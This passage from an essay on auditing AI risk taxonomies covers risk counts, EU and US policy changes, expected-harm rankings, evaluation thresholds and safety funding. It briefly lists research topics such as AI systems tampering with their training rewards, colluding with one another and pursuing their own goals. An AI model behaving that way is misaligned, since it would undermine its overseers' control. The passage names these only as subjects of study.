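| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | 16% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 14% |
| Privacy and security | 67% | 13% |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | 7% |
| Misinformation | 47% | 5% |

Slattery and colleagues adapted their domains from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which had six areas. They tried to fit their risks into those areas and changed the scheme when some didn't fit. Failures of AI system safety were among the risks that most often didn't fit, and they became a seventh domain, which is now the largest. This is good evidence that the method can correct its starting point. But Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting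 framework acts as a "lens". A team that began with a list of catastrophic risks might have put bias, privacy and misinformation in one domain and split loss of control into several.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, each entry in the repository links to its source, with quotations and page numbers, so anyone can check the coding against the original text. It is less certain that different coders would agree, because a single reviewer coded each risk, with discussion where needed, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks in the same way.

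### What a count of earlier lists can show

When many documents list a harm, many compilers thought it worth listing, so a general taxonomy that omits it should include an explanation. In the repository, for example, 63% of documents list unfair discrimination, and 60% list the category of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

The number of entries for a harm doesn't show how likely or severe it is, and Slattery and colleagues did not collect data on either. It is also a flawed measure of attention. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, make up 3% of the entries and competition between developers makes up 1%, even though competition appears in 21% of documents and multi-agent risks in only 7%. One document deals only with multi-agent risks and presumably splits them into many entries.

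Counting documents reduces that problem, but the documents aren't independent. Weidinger and colleagues wrote three of the 74, so one team's view of what matters is counted three times. Two of the three cover 13 subdomains each, and the third covers 15. One of the three also supplied the first version of the domain scheme.

Counts also depend on who wrote the documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative separately used a language model to rate a collection of AI governance documents against the same subdomains. Centralisation of power and environmental harm were among the five least covered, although 41% and 38% of the repository's documents list them. Legislators may consider these harms minor, or they may deal with them in competition and environmental law, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

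Low counts are especially hard to interpret for new dangers. The AI Incident Database, the public record that Rao and colleagues used, also has incidents sorted automatically into the MIT categories. It describes 23 subdomains, one fewer than the MIT repository now has. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the 2025 update added a subdomain for multi-agent risks. A classifier using the older list would put every multi-agent incident under another heading, and a reader of the totals might conclude that no such incidents had occurred.

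### Placing two taxonomies side by side

An auditor who suspects a gap in a taxonomy can compare it with one from a different research tradition. The comparison needs a table with a row for every harm that appears in either list. The auditor then marks:

- harms that appear in only one list;
- harms that one list splits finely and the other lumps together;
- who or what each list names as the cause;
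- who each list names as the victim.

Two much-cited documents from the repository make a good pair. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Renee Shelby of Google Research and colleagues wrote *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023). Slattery and colleagues' coding gives this result:

| Where the harm appears | Subdomains |
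|---|---|
| Hendrycks only | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; competition between developers; governance failure; AI pursuing its own goals |
| Both | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; centralisation of power |
| Shelby only | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance across groups; loss of privacy; false information; fraud and manipulation; overreliance; loss of human agency; environmental harm |
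| Neither | Toxic content; security weaknesses in AI systems; pollution of the information ecosystem; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

Together, the two documents cover 14 subdomains and leave out ten, and only two of the 14 appear in both. An auditor should check each gap against the original document, because Slattery and colleagues filed every risk under the single most relevant subdomain. If a document discusses unemployment as one result of an AI race, they could have filed that risk under the race and not under jobs.

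The MIT scheme's subdomain for toxic content groups child sexual abuse material with profanity and inflammatory political speech. The subdomain belongs to the domain "Discrimination and toxicity". An official who dropped that whole domain to concentrate on security would also drop child sexual abuse material, even though Peter Kyle put child sexual abuse on the AI Security Institute's list of serious crimes.

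Another subdomain combines cyberattacks with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies use the subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. A team could then tick off this one after testing only whether its model writes malware.

The cause listed for a harm affects which remedy seems appropriate. Among the repository's entries on unfair discrimination, 71% present an AI system as the cause and 13% a human, and only 2% present the outcome as intentional. Among those on fraud and manipulation, 81% present a human as the cause. Suppose an employer buys a hiring model, learns that it rejects older applicants and keeps using it. Listing the AI as the cause suggests retraining the model, while listing the employer suggests a fine.

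The MIT schemes have no field for the victim, so an auditor has to add one. Other frameworks include it. For example, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, that links each harm to the people or things harmed. The lack of such a field was a serious fault in the Eugenics Record Office's index. Staff indexed people by surname, trait and place, so the index would not lead a reader to what an asylum had done to a patient.

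### Comparing two research literatures

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly compared two whole fields, AI ethics and AI safety. For AI ethics, they collected all 1,775 papers published since 2018 in the proceedings of two conferences, one on AI, ethics and society and the other on fairness, accountability and transparency. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from the publications of 35 laboratories and researchers, including preprints.

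They drew up a taxonomy for each field, with 60 detailed risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One researcher then labelled every paper twice, once with the taxonomy of the paper's own field and once with both taxonomies combined. Each time, the researcher worked from the title and abstract and assigned up to three categories. Ethics papers that received a safety label, and safety papers that received an ethics label, showed where the fields overlap.

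Some risks appeared almost entirely in one field's writing. Ethics researchers wrote about people's inability to challenge automated decisions, the management of workers by algorithm, and data collection without consent. Safety researchers wrote about tampering with the signals that reward an AI in training, collusion between AI agents, and systems that improve themselves.

The shared headings often covered different concerns. Ethics and safety researchers both worry that nobody can explain what a model does. Ethics researchers ask whether a person affected by a decision gets an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers ask whether engineers understand the model well enough to monitor and control it. Both groups also study what happens when a model meets data unlike its training data. Safety researchers worry that it will perform badly, and ethics researchers worry that it will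 become unfair. A taxonomy with a single entry for "lack of interpretability" could satisfy both groups, but a company could then address that entry by funding only the work that helps engineers understand the model.

The choice of sources partly explains why some risks appear in only one field. A conference on fairness will attract papers on fairness, and researchers who study both subjects may publish elsewhere. Nobody independently checked the risk labels. The differences within shared headings are more useful to an auditor than the risks found in only one field, because comparing the headings alone would not have revealed them.

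Papers can also list a harm without working on it. Among the few papers that deal substantively with both fields or with the tensions between them, 42% to 50% named discrimination, exclusion or toxicity as a risk, depending on how they approached the other field, but only 18% to 25% contributed methods for fairness and inclusive design. Among all the other papers, the figures were closer together, at 35% and 30%. The individual differences from those other papers were not statistically significant, so the figures only hint that researchers who write about both fields cite discrimination more readily than they work on it.

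### Official lists that changed

An auditor can also compare an official list with its earlier drafts, since the reasons for each change are often recorded. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI went through three drafts before the final version of July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it have less administrative work to do to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

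Most of the code applies only to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission, 16 of the 18 commitments in the third draft applied only to these models. What counts as a systemic risk therefore matters a great deal to anyone a model might harm.

The first draft, of November 2024, listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The second draft, a month later, divided risks into two tiers. The upper tier included risks such as nuclear weapons and loss of human oversight, and the lower tier, "additional risks for consideration", covered risks to fundamental rights, infrastructure and public security. Critics objected that this made it optional to consider large-scale discrimination.

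The law firm Gilbert + Tobin dates the demotion of fundamental rights to the third draft, of March 2025, which put them in a category that developers had to address only if they found such a risk. Whichever draft made the decisive change, the final code names four risks, and discrimination isn't one of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over AI;
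- cyberattacks;
- manipulation of human behaviour and opinion.

Gilbert + Tobin also report the drafters' reason, which is that the developer of a general-purpose model may not know how other companies use it in their products, so those companies should be responsible for violations of rights. This reason concerns who can prevent the harm and doesn't imply that the harm is small. But it also applies to cyberattacks, since criminals use models in ways that the developer doesn't know about.

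Before release, a developer can test a model's hacking ability and also test for some discrimination, for example by giving the model two CVs that differ only in the name and checking whether it rates one higher. Other discrimination depends on what a bank or employer does with the model, so the argument that hacking is easier to test before release is a partial defence of the code.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, argued for keeping fundamental rights on the main list. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that companies will build a wide range of applications on the same few models, so a fault in one model could spread on an unprecedented scale. It also points out that the AI Act acknowledges international approaches that count bias, discrimination and loss of privacy among the risks. CDT's argument about scale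 is strong, because a biased model used by a thousand employers can harm far more people than any single biased employer could.

Kyle had taken bias off the British institute's list a month before the third EU draft, because he divided the work by type of threat, whereas the EU drafters divided it by who could act on a harm. Both took discrimination off the main list without needing to show that it had become less serious.

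In July 2025, the White House issued *America's AI Action Plan*. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The plan presented this as a way to protect free speech and American values. That is a view about the proper role of a government agency, and someone could hold it however much damage misinformation does.

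The instruction could affect a large part of NIST's guidance. Slattery and colleagues found ten of their 24 subdomains in a NIST document from 2024, and as many as four of those ten (false information, disinformation, environmental harm and unfair discrimination) are close to the banned subjects. How much changes depends on how NIST carries out the instruction. It could delete the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion" and still warn against a hiring model that rejects qualified women. An auditor should therefore compare the harms listed in the two versions, not only search for missing words.

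### Narrow lists and broad lists

Supporters of a narrow list usually argue that the most severe harms should take priority. An institute with few testers can do more good by checking thoroughly for help with biological weapons than by checking superficially for 24 kinds of harm. They also argue that some harms are easier to measure. A laboratory can find out in a few weeks whether a model writes working malware, but not whether it makes a country's culture more uniform. A body may also have to leave out a harm, such as discrimination, because the law assigns it to a different regulator.

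These are good reasons for dividing up the work, but they don't show that the remaining harms aren't risks. For each harm that a narrow list omits, an auditor can ask which body has taken it on, what powers that body has, and when those powers take effect. In Europe, the AI Act addresses discrimination by AI through its separate rules for high-risk systems, which also aim to protect fundamental rights. But Golpayegani and colleagues report that not all of the Act's obligations were in force by July 2026, a year after the final code. A harm can therefore be dropped from one list well before the rules meant to cover it apply in full.

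The best argument for broad lists is that harms and their remedies interact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Weidinger and colleagues, who reported that methods for reducing toxic language had made language models more biased against marginalised groups. A team that listed toxicity but not bias would have counted these methods as a success. A broad list also makes it easier to notice a harm that nobody is working on.

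Broad lists have weaknesses too. A list of 1,725 risks doesn't help a busy official decide where to start, and some of the entries don't describe risks. Slattery and colleagues excluded 87 from their causal coding for this reason, including one that read only "Governance - Regulation". Even the broadest document in the repository covers only 20 of the 24 subdomains, and the typical one covers eight. Critics who reject a list for leaving something out would have to reject every list. It is fairer to ask whether the compilers have explained what they omitted and whether somebody else is dealing with it.

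### Values in taxonomies of social harm

Lists of social harms need the same checks as lists of AI safety risks. People who criticise the AI safety community for building in its values without saying so sometimes treat the social lists as plain descriptions. The MIT description of toxic content includes material that "violates community norms", but communities disagree about pornography and political insults, so someone has to choose whose norms count. If a company in California chooses, users in Jakarta or Warsaw may find that the list treats their ordinary speech as a hazard or permits something they consider vile.

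"Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" is another contested entry. It covers AI that produces art, writing or code and so destabilises systems that depend on human work. An illustrator who loses commissions is harmed, but a small charity that can now afford illustrations benefits, and the category leaves out that benefit. Listing the change as a harm relies on a reasonable value judgement, either that the illustrator's loss matters more or that human work deserves protection however much buyers benefit.

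Deciding who counts as a victim also involves values. Golpayegani and colleagues describe a public repository of more than 2,200 AI incidents and controversies that records effects on individuals, society, the environment and the companies that provide the AI. Including the companies makes sense for an insurer, but a campaigner for people wrongly refused benefits might object to a scheme that also counts damage to a supplier's reputation as an impact.

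The hardest case is "unfair discrimination", because fairness has several precise meanings that can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a bank for loans, and 60 in the first group would repay but only 30 in the second. A model that predicts repayment perfectly approves 60 people from the first group and 30 from the second. This is fair if fairness means equal accuracy, because the model makes no mistakes about either group, but unfair if fairness means equal approval rates, because people in the first group are twice as likely to get a loan.

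To equalise the rates without changing the total of 90 loans, the bank would have to approve 45 people from each group. It would then refuse 15 people who would have repaid and lend to 15 who would not. Someone who thinks the second group's lower repayment reflects past exclusion, and that the bank should help correct it, will record the original model as a harm. Someone who thinks a bank should only predict repayment will record the equalised rates as the harm. Both could file their complaint under "unfair discrimination", and a count of the entries would add them together.

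## Checking the ranking: how weights decide which risk comes first

Two teams can agree on every definition and category in a taxonomy and still rank the risks differently. The usual measure is expected harm, which is probability times severity. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 papers on existential risk from AI, describes this measure as a way to make risks comparable. But the compilers still have to decide whose harm to count.

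In an invented example, hazard A has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, and hazard B has a 50% chance of killing 50 million.

A: 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths

B: 0.5 × 50 million = 25 million expected deaths

B comes first by about three to one. But humanity would carry on after B, whereas A would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later. If the compilers count *F* of those future people as well, A comes first when:

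0.001 × (8 billion + *F*) > 25 million

The two sides are equal when *F* is 17 billion. (For simplicity, this ignores the descendants that B's victims would have had.)

| What the compilers assume | A | B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 8 million | 25 million | B |
| 17 billion future people count too | 25 million | 25 million | Neither |
| 100 billion future people count too | 108 million | 25 million | A |
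| Only people now alive count, but A's probability is 0.5% | 40 million | 25 million | A |
| Only people now alive count, but B's probability is 10% | 8 million | 5 million | A |

In the second and third rows, the order changes because of an ethical premise, that people who don't yet exist should count. In the last two rows, it changes because of an empirical estimate. An auditor has to say which of these a ranking depends on, because they call for different responses. People who disagree about whether A's probability is 0.1% or 0.5% can look for more evidence, but evidence can't settle whether people who don't yet exist should count.

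The easiest way to find out is to calculate the break-even point for each input and ask whether an informed person could choose a value on the other side of it. For A's probability, the break-even point is about 0.31%. For the number of future people, it is 17 billion, which is plausible because about 130 million babies are born each year, so humanity would reach that number in roughly 130 years.

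Discounting can also determine which risk comes first. Suppose the compilers count every future birth but reduce its weight by 2% for each year of delay. All future births together then weigh about 130 million ÷ 0.02, or 6.5 billion, however long humanity lasts, and B stays first. Only a rate below about 0.8% could put A ahead. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, American agencies discount future costs and benefits at between 2% and 7% a year. A compiler who borrowed one of those rates as a technical convention would rank B first without ever discussing future generations.

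### Bostrom's argument from future lives

The best-known argument for putting extinction first uses a far larger number of future people. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That would allow 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

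If people eventually live as software and spread through space, Bostrom's estimate rises to 10⁵² lives. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, and calculates that reducing the risk by 10⁻²⁰ would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰ lives. The conclusion holds despite an error of a factor of ten billion, so it must depend much more on his ethical premises than on his estimates.

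Bostrom states those premises openly. He assumes that people's lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it happens or on whether the person already exists. He calls this a simplified version of one class of moral theories and doesn't try to prove it.

Bostrom derives a rule called maxipok from these premises: "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok would put A ahead of B even if B were certain and killed 4 billion people, as long as humanity could recover. B would matter mainly for its effect on later existential risks. Bostrom thinks that even saving a billion lives would matter more for its effect on those risks than for the lives themselves.

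Bostrom offers maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and accepts that there are other moral ends. A health ministry or national testing institute has duties to particular people, so it can't adopt the rule just by citing how many people could live in the future. It would have to explain why the rule should override those duties.

### Objections to counting future lives

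Many people reject the premise that the lives of people who don't exist yet are worth as much as the lives of people who do. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never come to exist lose nothing. A strict version of this view gives *F* no weight, which puts B first.

Bostrom himself has worked out what this view implies for AI, with startling results. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people now alive, who have on average about 40 years left. He supposes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400 years, and that launching one now has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching it increases life expectancy, compared with never doing so, if:

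(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. Under Bostrom's 2013 premises, a tiny reduction in extinction risk was worth more than a billion lives, but a different premise about who counts makes a very large risk of extinction acceptable.

The 97% also depends on a guess about how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. If it added only 20, the same inequality would allow a risk of up to 33%. And when Bostrom allows safety research to reduce the danger over time, the best choice is often to wait, though usually for less than ten years. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says he has left the interests of future generations for later work. In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he evidently wrote that he would not argue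 that the person-affecting stance is the correct one. The 97% assumes that stance, so quoting the figure without mentioning the assumption is a misuse of it.

Others object to letting very small probabilities decide anything. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, almost any project that could conceivably reduce the risk of extinction will rank above a vaccine that certainly works. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, complain of "false precision". They point out that probabilities of AI catastrophe come from asking experts about something unprecedented, not from counting repeated events. Bareis and colleagues similarly argue that such futures can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible.

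This is a good objection to multiplying 10⁵² by a guess, but a weaker one to taking A seriously, since households insure against dangers with a one-in-a-thousand chance. An auditor should distinguish the chance of the disaster from the chance that a particular project would prevent it. The disaster may have a 5% chance of happening while the project has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it.

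A high risk of extinction also lowers the number of future people we can expect. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it could expect to survive only about four more centuries. At the current birth rate, that would mean some 52 billion people, not 10¹⁶. That would still put A first, but it would no longer justify ignoring everything else.

Risk aversion can favour either hazard. Some people want to give large disasters extra weight, which favours A. If the compilers square the number of deaths before multiplying by the probability, A scores about fifty times as high as B, even if they count no future people. Others want to be fairly confident that their money will achieve something, which favours B. Stopping B has an even chance of saving 50 million people, while stopping A has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving anyone. A compiler who calls a ranking "cautious" should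 therefore say which kind of caution they mean.

Expected deaths also don't reflect who dies. Suppose B's 50 million victims would be the poorest people in the world, and the compilers decide that justice requires counting each of their deaths three times. B's weighted expected deaths rise to 75 million, and A matches that only if the compilers also count about 67 billion future people.

Müller and Spielkamp make a more radical objection on grounds of justice. They accept that future people matter, but argue that these calculations give rights and dignity too little weight because both are hard to quantify, so the results look neutral but favour utilitarianism. Giving dignity more weight wouldn't satisfy them, because they think basic rights limit what anyone may do, and benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation.

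A defender of ranking can reply that a testing institute with ten staff still has to decide what to test first, and that if it refuses to compare harms openly, it will compare them implicitly when it sets its budget. That seems correct for the order of work. But it doesn't answer the objection when a remedy would violate somebody's rights. A taxonomy should rule out such remedies before it ranks anything.

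### The case from present lives alone

Shulman and Thornley try to avoid the dispute over future generations. They think a government that took the longtermist argument literally would demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. No democracy would keep such a policy, so they use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the method governments already apply to road safety.

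They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they take Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. They then propose a set of measures, mainly against pandemics, that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

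1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of under 9 billion, so the measures reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing one death is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
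5. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The benefit exceeds the cost even if people not yet born are given no weight. The weakest input is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds, and they find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. With the $517 billion figure, the measures would cost more than they are worth if they reduced the risk by less than about 0.08 points. That leaves little margin, though Shulman and Thornley's best estimate of the reduction is 0.5 points.

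The result is also weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. By the same arithmetic, that part would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.002 points to be worth funding for living Americans. This is a strong argument for spending some money on AI safety, but it doesn't show that AI should come first.

Probability matters most to the ranking. If A is an AI catastrophe and Ord's 10% estimate is anywhere near right, A's probability is far above the 0.31% at which it would outrank B on present lives alone. Shulman and Thornley also cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. But disempowerment need not kill anyone, and they acknowledge that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions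 were reworded. A sceptic who thinks the true figure is 0.01% would put B first. Neither ranking depends on counting future generations, so refuting longtermism does not by itself refute the case for ranking extinction highly.

### Where to set the alarm

A ranking often has a threshold, so its compilers have to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. That decision depends partly on values because of inductive risk, as it did with the suspect aircraft engine.

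*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument that doing science requires value judgments. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job, but no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely. They must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked the question.

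Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found that the same problem arises earlier in research, before anyone accepts a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists examined the slides from the female rats three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours in the same slides. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree and settled cases by majority vote.

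A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, which may lead to weak regulation and damage to public health, while one who calls them all cancers may cause needless costs for industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because they could still have recognized the livers of rats on higher doses by other signs of poisoning. Regulators who saw only the final count would not have known that the pathologists had made these choices.

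Developers of AI face the same choice when they test for dangerous capabilities. Suppose the tests leave a probability *p* that a new model could seriously help somebody build a biological weapon. A false alarm has a cost *C*, which includes delay and safeguards that obstruct honest biologists. A miss has a cost *M*. If safeguards would prevent the harm, raising the alarm is the better choice when:

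*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *M*)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound when *p* reaches 20%, but if a miss is 999 times as bad, it should sound at 0.1%. Better tests can improve the estimate of *p*, but they don't measure how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy required them for any model it couldn't show to be far enough below the danger threshold, and it reported that it "could not rule out the need". It also acknowledged that the safeguards might sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic had therefore judged that leaving out necessary safeguards would be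 much worse than applying unnecessary ones. That judgment is defensible, and the company disclosed enough for readers to see it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows that companies set different kinds of thresholds for cyber-attacks. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, such as attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional expected harm would follow. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no threshold for cyber-attacks.

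Anterola and colleagues want to translate these thresholds into expected harm per year, which would make them comparable but leave two important choices open. One is the baseline. Worldwide damage from cybercrime is estimated at about $500 billion a year, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A 2% increase caused by AI would add $10 billion a year on the first baseline and about $330 million on the second. Anterola and colleagues prefer the global baseline because a threshold based only on reported losses would greatly understate the harm, but they treat that figure only as a rough guide.

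The other choice is the line between tolerable and intolerable harm. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. If these thresholds are used as weights, a death counts the same as a serious injury, and either counts the same as about $20 million in property damage. The Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main value for preventing a death in 2021. Legislators probably didn't intend to set an exchange rate between lives and property, but a company that ranks its risks by this definition will be using one.

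Whoever sets a threshold should do so before seeing the results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds when designing a test rather than debating them during the evaluation. Otherwise, a company that wants to release a model can look at the score and then decide that the threshold was too strict.

### Leaving the values to others

Under the value-free ideal, the testers would report a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and officials who answer to the public would decide whether 5% is too high. Rudner replied that reporting 5% already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which could also be wrong. This reply isn't decisive, since testers who are unsure of 5% can report a range from 1% to 10%. But a range wide enough for testers to be confident in it may be too wide to help the officials. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy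 advisor makes value judgments* that advisers can't avoid value judgments when they communicate their findings to policymakers.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) defend the value-free ideal more fully in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable*. They argue that scientists can set standards of evidence on scientific grounds, and that a significance test shows only whether there is a real difference in the data. In their view, accepting a theory takes many kinds of evidence, and deciding to act on it is a separate matter. They also fear that using social values would encourage wishful thinking and make agreement harder, because people disagree about values more stubbornly than about data.

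For AI thresholds, the ideal works well at the last step. A company can publish its estimate of *p* separately from its decision, so that a regulator who fears a miss more than the company does can decide differently. The ideal works less well for the judgments Douglas describes, such as whether a half-correct answer about a pathogen counts as dangerous help. Testers can still score the doubtful answers both ways and publish both results. If the model stays on the same side of the threshold either way, the disagreement over values doesn't affect the result. In biology, even scoring both ways may not produce a usable number, because Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support a quantitative threshold.

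### Eugenic accounts of public cost

The fear of wishful thinking has some basis in the history of eugenics, whose supporters also ranked dangers by cost. Their favourite figure came from *The Jukes* (1877), Richard Dugdale's study of a New York family with many paupers and convicts. Dugdale added up items such as poor relief, prison and theft, and put the cost to the public at about $1.3 million over 75 years. He thought better surroundings could help such families a great deal. Eugenicists quoted his total more often than that opinion, and in 1916 Arthur Estabrook of the Eugenics Record Office raised the total to about $2.1 million.

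In the 1920s the American Eugenics Society took the same kind of accounting to fairs. One exhibit had a light that flashed every 15 seconds, and each flash stood for another $100 of public money spent on people with "bad heredity", or about $210 million a year. The sum depends on classifying everyone in prisons and asylums as a hereditary case. More basically, even a correct total would have counted only the expense to taxpayers and given no weight to the people it classified.

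The effect of leaving them out is easy to see in an invented case. An institution spends $200 a year on a patient and expects to do so for 40 years, a total of $8,000. If it sterilises and discharges her for $100, it saves $7,900. A full account would be:

net benefit = $7,900 − (*w* × the patient's loss)

Here *w* is the weight given to her interests. When *w* is zero, the operation is worthwhile however much she wanted children, and her early death in the institution would also count as a saving. Virginia's legislators, who wanted to reduce the cost of the state's institutions, could find only a reason for sterilisation in such an account.

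A weight of zero also distorts diagnosis. In the formula for the alarm, *C* is the harm done by a false alarm. For a eugenic field worker, a false alarm meant labelling a healthy person "feeble-minded", which harmed that person. If that harm counts for nothing, *C* and the threshold are both zero, so the slightest suspicion justifies the label. Rudner's argument doesn't recommend this, but somebody with a eugenicist's values could follow it to that conclusion. Anyone who sets a threshold by weighing errors should say who suffers from each kind.

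An auditor can look for zero weights in an AI ranking by listing everyone the hazard or its remedy would affect and checking whether the calculation includes them. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation omits everyone outside the United States, as they acknowledge, but including foreigners would only strengthen their case for spending more. Bostrom's 97% figure omits future generations, and including them could reverse the result. The eugenic accounts omitted the people who would undergo the operation.

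## Tracing who pays for the research and who staffs it

Somebody paid for the eugenicists' accounts of public cost, and it was never the patients. An auditor who has checked a taxonomy's definitions, categories and weights should therefore find out who funded the research behind it and who carried it out. The check has five parts:

1. **Funders and shares.** Write down how much each funder contributes, both to the organisation that wrote the taxonomy and to the field it draws on. Note who chooses the grants, because several donors may follow one adviser.
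2. **Theory of harm.** Record what each funder says it wants to prevent.
3. **Financial interests.** Ask what each funder would gain or lose if the research came out differently.
4. **People on both sides.** Look for anyone who has worked for both the funder and the recipient, or who assesses grants while running an organisation that receives them.
5. **Refusals and gaps.** Find out what the funder turned down, and what nobody proposed because they expected a refusal.

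An auditor can use information about who funds and staffs the research to see where a harm is most likely to be missing from the list, but not to prove a finding false.

### The main funders of AI safety

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to AI safety at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than it had given the field in total by 2023 ($330 million, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*).

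| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | About $60 million | About $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | About $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million | About $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $20–40 million |

The first and last rows use the funders' own figures, from Coefficient's post and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* and call for 2026 applications. The other rows are rough public estimates. On these numbers, Coefficient supplied about three-quarters of the money in 2025 and will supply a little under 60% in 2026. The shares are approximate because the table omits small funders and some funders pass money to one another. Mary Harriman paid a larger share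 of the Eugenics Record Office's early costs, about 90%, but she was funding one office rather than a whole field.

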